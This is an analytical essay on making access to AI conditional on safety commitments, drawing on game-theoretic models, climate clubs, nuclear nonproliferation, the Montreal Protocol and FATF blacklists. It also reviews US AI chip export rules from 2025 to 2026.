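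Higher stakes can make the bargain more likely. In the example above, a state that loses the race is 4 units worse off in each later period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this to 1, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would never offer it, because losing is no longer bad enough for the leader to give the laggard access in return for restraint.

### Why the bargain can work without verification

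The bargain can hold even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing research in secret. A laggard that cheats has to pay for research, even though it would get the leader's older discoveries for free. It can't use its own discoveries widely without revealing them, and an accident would also expose the secret research. If transformative AI is probably far away, or if accidents are likely or damaging, the chance of overtaking the leader may not be worth the expense. In other cases secret research is worthwhile, so the leader expects it and refuses to share.

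Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can't see what the leader has discovered. In this case, the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so it ends the agreement. The agreement can still be worthwhile for both until then.

In each of these versions, only one side is unable to check on the other. The model does not cover the harder case, in which both rivals hide their research. Stafford and Trager expect that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

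Sharing discoveries can work in some cases where paying the laggard would fail, and the reverse is also true. If the leader pays with money, its lead keeps growing until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. Expecting this, the laggard would start racing shortly before the payments were due to end, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the two would never make a deal. This problem arises when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is far off.

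Hosted access is probably more like payment than like shared discoveries. Stafford and Trager mention an API as a way to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works, though they do not model one. The laggard would use the leader's AI while its own ability to build AI fell behind. A serious rival would therefore have little to fall back on if the leader closed its account.

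### When sharing brings a laggard into the race

Sharing can also start the race it is meant to prevent. Dennis and colleagues warn that a laggard that has given up may try again if new technology brings it close enough to win. The bargain described above avoids this by keeping the gap constant. In the numerical example, if the leader gave away one discovery too many, its lead would fall from two to one and the laggard would prefer to race.

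*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), another preliminary draft, examines how recklessly two states behave when they compete to deploy a technology that neither fully understands. Each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

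The laggard's choice depends on how well its technology works and on its enmity, Stafford and colleagues' term for how much it would hate to lose to this particular rival. A laggard with very poor technology waits, because even a reckless attempt would probably fail. If it receives some help and enmity is high, it may risk a reckless attempt. If it catches up completely, it can compete using a version it understands better, and the danger may fall again. Giving a bitter rival moderate help could therefore be more dangerous than giving it very little help or enough to catch up.

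When there is less enmity, however, the laggard waits until it has caught up before deploying, so helping it catch up increases the danger. Stafford and colleagues caution against treating these results as general advice to widen or narrow the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, less enmity never increases the minimum risk of disaster.

Even sharing safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster. In an example with low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful versions when deploying one carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If research reduces that chance to just under 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk rises. A much larger improvement would reduce the overall risk even with both states deploying them. This qualifies the claim about defensive tools.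 A system that detects epidemics protects people whatever a rival does, but making a dangerous weapon slightly more reliable may persuade the rival to use it.

### Climate clubs and self-enforcing treaties

Economists have studied the decision to join an agreement in much more detail for climate change. A country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts whether or not it makes any itself. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) illustrates the problem with a simple model in which a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to the global damage from an extra ton of emissions, multiplied by its share of world output. With ten equal countries, each would set a tenth of the price that would be best for the world. Given the actual sizes of national economies, the average price would be about 12 percent of the best one.

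A treaty without penalties improves on this only slightly. Two countries can both gain by agreeing to a higher carbon price, since each then takes account of the damage to the other. But as more countries join, the agreed price rises and membership becomes more expensive. A country that leaves saves that cost and still benefits from most of the others' emissions cuts. In Nordhaus's model, when countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would reach a fifth of the efficient level.

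The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory of self-enforcing treaties in work published in 1994 and 2003. No world government can force a state to keep its promises, so a self-enforcing treaty has to be in the interest of each member separately and of all of them together. Nordhaus reports Barrett's conclusion that stable climate agreements tend to have few members. Barrett also reviewed existing treaties and found very few that got countries to contribute much more to a global public good than they would have anyway. Those that succeeded used external penalties, which come from another part of the countries' relationship, such as trade.

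This is a problem for an AI agreement whose main reward is that other countries hold back. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, members' restraint would also make countries outside the agreement safer, just as countries outside a climate treaty benefit from other countries' cuts. That safety adds nothing to what a country gains by joining, so the draft depends heavily on its sanctions.

Nordhaus's solution is a climate club. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff makes staying out less attractive, and a country can escape it by joining. Nordhaus calculates that a relatively low tariff would lead to high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton. *Climate Club*, Peterson's policy proposal based on this work, gives the tariff as 4 percent. Without penalties, Nordhaus finds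 no stable coalition that makes more than minimal emissions cuts.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, tested the idea with a more detailed model of world trade, based mainly on data for 2014. The club's founders move first, and other countries then decide whether to join or face tariffs designed to serve the members' own interests. Non-members can retaliate with their own tariffs. With the European Union and the United States as founders, every country joins at carbon prices up to $53 a ton, and at that price global emissions fall by 18.6 percent. If China is also a founder, the price can rise to $89 and emissions fall by 28 percent, which is 68 percent of the reduction an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve.

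Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also tested carbon border taxes, which charge for the carbon in imports but don't exempt countries that join a club. These taxes reduced emissions by only a further 1.3 percent, which is 3.4 percent of the further reduction that ideal carbon pricing could achieve. Tariffs achieve far more when a government can avoid them by changing its policy. A plain AI export ban has the same weakness as the border taxes, because a government can't avoid it by changing its policy.

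China's effect on the results also matters for AI, because the larger the founders' share of the market, the less a country can gain by staying outside and trading with everyone else. If the United States and China offered frontier AI on the same conditions, other countries would have fewer alternatives and might accept stricter rules. If they compete for customers, each gives the countries that the other is trying to regulate a better alternative.

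### Where AI breaks the assumptions

A climate club can do a lot of good without including everyone, because cuts by countries responsible for 90 percent of emissions still help even if the others don't join. The same level of participation would not be a near-complete success for an AI scheme aimed at catastrophic risks, because a single country outside it could still cause a catastrophe.

Penalising outsiders may also cost AI suppliers more than it costs climate clubs. One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply. A country that imposes a tariff collects revenue, whereas a supplier that refuses to sell AI loses revenue and may lose the customer to a competitor. Companies and allied governments would therefore be tempted to keep selling, especially to large markets.

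Losing access to AI is also a narrower penalty than a tariff on all exports. It would hardly affect a country that uses little AI, while a tariff could still affect that country's farmers and factories. Early schemes may therefore have little leverage over the countries that most need development help, and more over countries whose economies already depend on AI.

Models of climate agreements usually hold a country's alternatives fixed, but in AI those alternatives can change within months. A country might join when its outside option is worth 2, and a year later a new open-weight model might raise that to 8. The country would then have reason to leave, taking any chips and weights it had received. The supplier would have to keep improving its offer to maintain the same surplus.

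A widening lead could also end cooperation. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that other governments may refuse a deal if they merely expect the leader to become able to break its promises with few consequences. Stafford and Trager assume that both states have the same chance of making a discovery whenever they do research. If the leader's AI sped up the leader's own research, the laggard's threat to race would be weaker even if the gap in discoveries stayed the same, and the leader would have less reason to keep sharing.

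Their model also treats discoveries as separate units that are safe to hand over, but real AI research has no obvious unit. Stafford and Trager suggest the leader could share everything it had learned by a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. In their model, tested knowledge carries no accident risk for the recipient, but a government could still use a working AI system for surveillance or weapons. Dennis and colleagues think the harm from misuse and added competition could sometimes outweigh the international benefits of sharing.

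Finally, the models treat each country as one decision-maker that adds up its gains and losses. Nordhaus deliberately leaves out partisan and ideological motives. In practice, hospitals and small businesses might gain from access while a few AI developers paid to comply with the safety rules. If those developers had more influence over the government, it might reject an offer that would benefit the country overall, or accept the offer and then fail to enforce the rules against them.

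## What happened when access to other technologies and markets was made conditional?

Governments have put conditions on access to civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s, on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals since the 1980s, and on access to international finance since 2000. In each field, most countries eventually accepted the rules. Many had other reasons to do so, which makes it hard to tell how much the conditions contributed.

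### The nuclear bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) describes the agency's purpose as reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. The agency helps countries with civilian projects and applies safeguards to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material or facilities to military use. The United States also supplied countries directly. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, reports that in the 1960s it gave Iran a research reactor and the weapons-grade uranium to run it.

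The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, made the exchange more formal. It recognises only the five countries that had tested a device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, an inequality that many other members resent. Article II commits all other members not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. It also bars every member from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to any country outside the five unless safeguards apply to the material. Article IV affirms members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on members to help others develop it if they can.

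These rules left a large gap, because a country outside the treaty had to accept inspection of what it imported but could run other nuclear facilities without inspection. The United States closed the gap for its own exports in 1978 by requiring safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, did the same only in 1992. For the treaty's first two decades, a non-member could therefore buy reactors from some suppliers without accepting the main condition that members had to meet.

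Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In the usual account, countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of nuclear disarmament. A collection of reviews by historians, H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), disputes this account and describes how the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons for reasons that were not noble. A country that relied on a superpower for protection, or had never wanted a bomb, could sign without caring much about access to civilian nuclear technology.

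Suppliers also weakened the bargain themselves, because a government that could get a reactor by opposing a supplier's rival gained little more by renouncing nuclear weapons. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of states between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. Countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely than others to receive technology, and countries that had legally renounced them were less likely. Fuhrmann found very little support for the idea that suppliers were trying to prevent proliferation.

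The conditions worked better when a country already depended on the supplier. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to import plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. Either process can produce material for a bomb. Miller reports that in every case the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to make nuclear fuel, and Taiwan later accepted the same condition. Cleary notes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that American officials then distanced themselves from the term "Gold Standard" for such agreements.

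Nuclear suppliers had a commercial reason to avoid setting a standard that other buyers might refuse. In New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a US official argues that an American agreement serves nonproliferation better than a deal between the same country and a competing supplier. If so, the United States may do better to relax a condition than to lose the sale. AI suppliers with capable competitors would face the same choice.

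### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Conditional access would be counterproductive if it gave countries the means to do what they had promised not to do. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation gave countries those means. Foreign help trains scientists and creates an agency with an interest in nuclear work, so a government that later feels threatened finds a weapons programme cheaper and easier to start. Across the cooperation agreements he studied, countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. He also traces the link in the Indian and Pakistani weapons programmes.

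*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which earlier studies had left out. Much of the programme is unrelated to weapons, such as its work on uses of radiation in medicine and farming. But countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This finding is troubling for anyone designing an access scheme, because the IAEA also inspected the countries it helped.

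Other scholars doubt that civilian nuclear help as a whole led to the spread of weapons. Matthew Kroenig, one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010), had found that countries were more likely to acquire the bomb after receiving sensitive assistance, meaning bomb designs or technology for enrichment or reprocessing. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. His main example is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received a great deal of foreign help but never built a bomb.

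Miller made the most direct challenge by asking whether countries running or building nuclear power stations were more likely to start a weapons programme. He did not count research reactors or paper agreements. The table gives the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme between 1954 and 2000, before adjusting for wealth or security.

| Country's situation that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
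|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

When Miller counts reactors under construction, countries with an energy programme look more than twice as likely to seek the bomb. But those countries were also richer and more industrial. Once he allows for this, the difference shrinks and could easily be due to chance. In seven of his nine statistical models, countries with energy programmes were slightly less likely to seek the bomb, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. Among countries with a weapons programme, those that also had an energy programme were not much more likely to get the bomb: four out of nine succeeded, compared with three out of eight without one.

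Miller gives two reasons why the extra technical ability did not lead to more bombs. A public energy programme draws the attention of inspectors and intelligence agencies, so a weapons effort alongside it is easier to find. The energy programme also makes sanctions more damaging, because most power reactors use fuel that only 12 countries produce, and 11 of them belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A government that wanted a bomb could avoid both problems by working in secret without any power stations, as Israel, North Korea and Syria did.

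Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than they seem to. More than 20 of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power station, so they received some knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. Fuhrmann's result may mostly reflect cases like these, while Miller's may mostly reflect countries that went on to build reactors. Neither result is secure, because the percentages in the table correspond to only about 15 new weapons programmes in nearly half a century, and only one of them, Argentina's, began in a country with a working power reactor. Fuhrmann's other work also suggests that suppliers favoured countries that already wanted the bomb. If so, some of those countries may have sought civilian help because they were considering weapons.

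For AI, the kind of help probably matters more than the amount. A supplier can cut off hosted access, just as it can stop delivering reactor fuel. Training engineers or handing over model weights is more like teaching a country to enrich uranium.

### What happened to North Korea, India and Iran

North Korea is one of the clearer examples of a country that joined the nuclear treaty to obtain technology. In 1985 the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor, on condition that it join. It joined that year, but construction of the Soviet reactor never began. When it joined, North Korea was already secretly building a different reactor that could produce plutonium. American intelligence had noticed the site in 1982, and realised in 1984 that the reactor was larger and better suited to making plutonium than first thought. North Korea did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors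 until 1992. The agency then concluded that North Korea had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

North Korea threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and the United States responded with a better offer. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. An international consortium began building the first reactor only in 2002. Work stopped the following year, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The UN Security Council did not impose nuclear sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea tested a bomb.

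The treaty allows a member to leave on three months' notice and does not require it to return what it obtained as a member. The more serious failure with North Korea was that it had been breaking the rules for years before it left. Of the cases Roberts examines in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, North Korea's was the only one in which the IAEA detected violations. Roberts adds that governments have no agreed way of dealing with a country that may be breaking the rules.

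India never joined the treaty, so it did not break it when it exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules gradually shut India out of most nuclear trade. India continued its weapons programme and tested again in 1998. In July 2005, however, President George W. Bush agreed to reopen civilian nuclear trade with India. His secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, told Congress that India was a "natural partner", and Fuhrmann explains the deal as an attempt to balance China's growing power.

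In 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test. It kept its weapons and left its military facilities closed to inspectors. Supporters could point out that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. But a country considering a similar offer would also notice that India had waited 34 years and then received most of the benefits of membership while keeping the bomb. In the previous section's model, a threat of exclusion works only if the threatened country expects the exclusion to last. India's size and its position next to China gave the suppliers a reason to end its exclusion.

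Iran is a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has always said its nuclear programme is peaceful. Power reactors use uranium enriched to a few percent, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent and cut back its nuclear work, and the powers lifted sanctions in return. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump nevertheless left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and eventually enriched some uranium to 60 percent.

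In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement, which restores earlier UN sanctions unless the Security Council votes to prevent it. They wanted Iran to readmit inspectors, resume talks and account for its enriched uranium. In late September 2025 the IAEA confirmed that inspections had restarted. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the sanctions failed the same day, with four votes for and nine against, according to Asianet Newsable's *Iran Sanctions Set to Return as UN Confirms Nuclear Inspections Resume*. The sanctions, including restrictions on banking and oil, returned that weekend. Iran called them legally void, and Russia suggested that it might not enforce them.

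Another war began in February 2026, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, but by mid-November they still had not seen the bombed sites. They could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the agency estimates could make up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, JNS reported in *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

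Iran has set its own conditions for access to the damaged sites. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors would not see them until the war had ended for good and Iran's demands had been met. He suspected the request for inspections was meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran says it has not suspended its safeguards obligations and that military threats prevent it from fully meeting them, according to Nhân Dân's *Iran nêu điều kiện khôi phục hoạt động thanh sát hạt nhân*. On 12 November Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, urged the leadership to consider leaving the treaty, according to The Insider (2026).

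Iran's behaviour between 2015 and 2018 suggests that sanctions relief could secure restraint for as long as it lasted. Iran then learned from American policy that it could meet the conditions and still lose the relief. The bombing created another problem, because a government has good reason to keep inspectors away if it thinks their findings will help an enemy choose targets. The same problem could arise under an AI agreement such as MIRI's draft, which combines inspections with the possible use of force.

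Nuclear material is also easier for inspectors to monitor than AI would be. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount that matters for a bomb, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. Inspectors can weigh uranium and look for what is missing, whereas a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. Chips are easier to count than copies of weights, but O'Keefe points out that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. He also notes that nuclear inspection procedures took decades to develop.

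### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. They also damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required members to phase out CFCs.

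The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members and, a few years later, stop selling to them. They also had to refuse imports containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, which would have affected most electronics, but decided that customs officers could not enforce such a ban. A country that stayed out could therefore lose both its supply of CFCs and some of its export markets.

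A non-member could escape these restrictions without joining if the members' meeting found that it was following the same limits on CFCs and had supplied the data to show it. Taiwan, which could not join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, followed the phase-out schedule anyway to protect its exports. An AI scheme could use a similar exception for a country that was willing to follow the safety rules but could not, for political reasons, sign an agreement led by the United States.

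Poorer countries that produced mainly for their own people had less reason to care about the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The protocol gave those with low consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join unless richer countries helped pay for the change. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

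Some of this would have happened without any threat or payment. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion and that the agreement would bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion, so its government needed no outside incentive. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, said in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements.

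Replacing CFCs was also easier than companies had feared. Electronics manufacturers, for example, found that they could clean circuit boards with water or change the soldering process so that the boards needed no cleaning, and some of them saved money. Companies looked for these substitutes partly because they knew the protocol would end the market for CFCs.

The trade restrictions probably mattered most to exporters that were neither rich enough to lead nor poor enough to rely on the fund. South Korea was expanding its CFC production when the protocol came into force, but it joined in 1992 after its manufacturers realised they might lose foreign customers for their cars and appliances. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the restrictions also reassured existing members, because CFC producers could not move to a country outside the agreement and sell from there. Members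 hardly ever had to enforce the restrictions, since almost everyone joined. This fits Barrett's explanation, but members would also have had little to enforce if substitutes had become so cheap that countries joined without being threatened.

Countries that broke the rules of the Montreal Protocol received help as well as pressure, and neither Russia nor China was expelled. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop producing CFCs on time. The other members restricted its CFC exports, while foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. Nearly two decades later, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and emissions fell again.

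AI suppliers could also combine trade limits, money and an exception for outsiders who follow the rules, but their trade limits would be less credible. CFC producers were leaving the market anyway, so refusing to sell to outsiders cost them little, which would not be true of AI companies. CFC users could also switch to a chemical that did nearly the same job. For a hospital, hosted access to a foreign model may work as well as a national one, but a government that wants its own frontier model for military or political reasons has no such substitute.

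### Financial blacklists

Almost every country needs foreign banks, so whoever controls access to the financial system can put pressure on almost any country. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and since 2001 its standards have covered terrorist financing as well as money laundering. The FATF has about 40 members, and its regional partners cover most other countries. Experts from other countries assess each country's laws against 40 recommendations. Since 2013 they have also rated how well the laws work in practice, using 11 further measures.

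A country that does poorly in its assessment usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, the FATF may add it to a public "grey list" and agree on reforms with its government. The smaller "black list" has included North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the FATF asks its members to take measures against the worst offenders on it. The FATF publishes both lists three times a year and removes a country once assessors have confirmed the reforms. This gives a listed country a much clearer way to restore its standing than the nuclear regime offers.

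When the FATF puts a country on its grey list, banks treat the listing as a warning. They ask for more documents, charge more or decline the business, although the list does not require them to stop dealing with the country and the FATF cannot close accounts itself. This partly solves the problem of who bears the burden of enforcement, which Trager and colleagues raise for AI. Banks that avoid grey-listed countries do so to protect themselves from fines, so no government has to persuade them to make a sacrifice.

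In a 2019 article and in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on the list were quicker than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF required. She argues that banks and investors react to the listing, and local firms and officials then press for a change in the law. The FATF first listed Thailand, for example, in 2010 and moved it to a more serious category in 2012. The Thai government passed new legislation in early 2013, and the FATF took the country off the list that June.

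Estimates of the financial damage vary. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records of payments between banks and found a smaller effect, with up to 10 percent fewer payments arriving from abroad and no clear change in outgoing payments. Some of the lost business may reflect the problems that led the FATF to list a country, rather than the listing itself. The legal changes are easier to attribute to the list because governments often passed the specific laws the FATF had asked for.

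Passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 percent of assessed countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent ten years earlier, but most still applied them poorly. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and asked more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries to set up companies for them. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens, some of which had been on early blacklists, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

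That result suggests that outside pressure can improve real conduct, and that the countries applying the pressure may escape it. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but it did not go on the grey list. A certification body for AI would have the same problem if its leading members made the chips and models that every other country wanted.

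The harm also reaches people who have done nothing wrong. Banks sometimes find it cheaper to drop all money-transfer firms or charities that serve a risky country than to check each one, which makes it harder for migrants to send money home. In 2021 the FATF acknowledged that governments and banks had misapplied its standards in ways that excluded people from banking and restricted legitimate charities. In 2020 Turkey passed a law giving its interior ministry wider powers to inspect charities and suspend their staff, and presented it as a response to the FATF's criticism. The FATF still put Turkey on the grey list in 2021.

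Of the three regimes, this one is the most like hosted access to AI, because private companies provide a service that customers need every day and can withdraw it without anyone's help. An AI company that feared a fine might respond to a warning about a country as banks do, by closing more accounts than any government had asked it to. But a bank customer in a grey-listed country has few ways around the dollar system, while an AI customer may be able to switch to another supplier or download an open-weight model.

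## How has conditional access to AI worked since 2025?

In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for selling advanced AI chips to almost every country. President Donald Trump's administration abandoned it four months later. Since then the US government has mostly decided on access to chips country by country and company by company. In June 2026 it extended export controls to the use of two AI models.

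### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule divided the world into three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains. Close allies could buy chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, still could not buy them. All other countries formed a middle group, whose companies could buy small quantities freely but had to meet conditions to buy more.

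The limits used Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, as their unit. A company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A whole country could import the equivalent of 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, and twice as many if its government signed an agreement with the United States. The US government hoped other governments would adopt American technology standards and protections in return for the extra chips.

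Cloud companies could exceed the limits if they met strict security standards and reported on their operations. American cloud companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any single middle-group country. The rule covered model weights too. A developer that trained a model on one of the very largest clusters could send its weights only to companies based in the allied group.

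A government in the middle group could therefore know in advance what it would gain by signing. Carnegie judged that 50,000 chips would cover most of these countries' commercial needs, so doubling the allowance gave most of them little reason to change their laws. India was an exception because it was likely to reach its limit quickly.

The rule also set out no way, such as a list of reforms, for a country to move from the middle group to the favoured one. Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle group, and Israel and India were among the countries that complained.

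The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would rescind it. It did not formally do so until November 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Officials then wrote that the rule had "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule was the most detailed conditional offer any government has made on AI chips, but it produced no evidence about whether countries would have accepted it.

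### What replaced it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, kept its older licence requirements for embargoed countries and for another group that included the Gulf states and Central Asia. Elsewhere, it did not enforce a licence requirement unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau. For the next 18 months, a data-centre company in Malaysia or Brazil could buy chips without a licence and without its government having to promise anything.

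In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for particular foreign markets, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The conditions apply mainly to the American sellers. The government wants to win foreign customers before a competitor does, so it has little reason to demand much of them.

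The United States had more leverage in the Gulf, where buyers still needed licences. It agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and BIS wrote the chip terms into American law in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS no longer requires a licence for advanced chips going to Emirati government agencies, two AI companies based in the UAE, or a list of American AI companies and their Emirati subsidiaries. Other companies must ask BIS to add them to the list or apply for licences. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) therefore calls the framework entity-specific.

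Unusually, the two Emirati companies must apply to BIS to keep their approval if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027.

BIS gives several reasons for granting the UAE these terms, so it is hard to say what the UAE did to earn them. Another government could copy some of what BIS describes, such as controlling trade in sensitive goods and working with a BIS officer stationed in the country to stop smugglers from using its ports. But BIS also mentions the UAE's help against Iran, its role in a recent American military operation and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. A country with equally good export controls but no such investments can't tell whether it would get the same treatment. Fuhrmann found a similar pattern in nuclear trade, where suppliers tended to help their allies.

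Fourteen months passed between the agreement with the UAE and the rule, though licences could have let some shipments go ahead in the meantime. The delay fits an earlier warning from the Carnegie Endowment about country-by-country deals. Carnegie doubted that the State and Commerce Departments had enough staff to negotiate dozens of them. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single arrangement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

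### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS released a broader replacement on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think too many chips sent there end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments monthly.

Governments of the five countries can influence how BIS treats their companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will consider how well a country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. A government that wants more chips has a reason to police its own traders. But BIS will also weigh American foreign policy interests, and it has set no standard that guarantees a licence or removes a country from the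 list. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Vanguard USA reports that countries tolerating evasion could also face import restrictions or have companies put on a trade blacklist.

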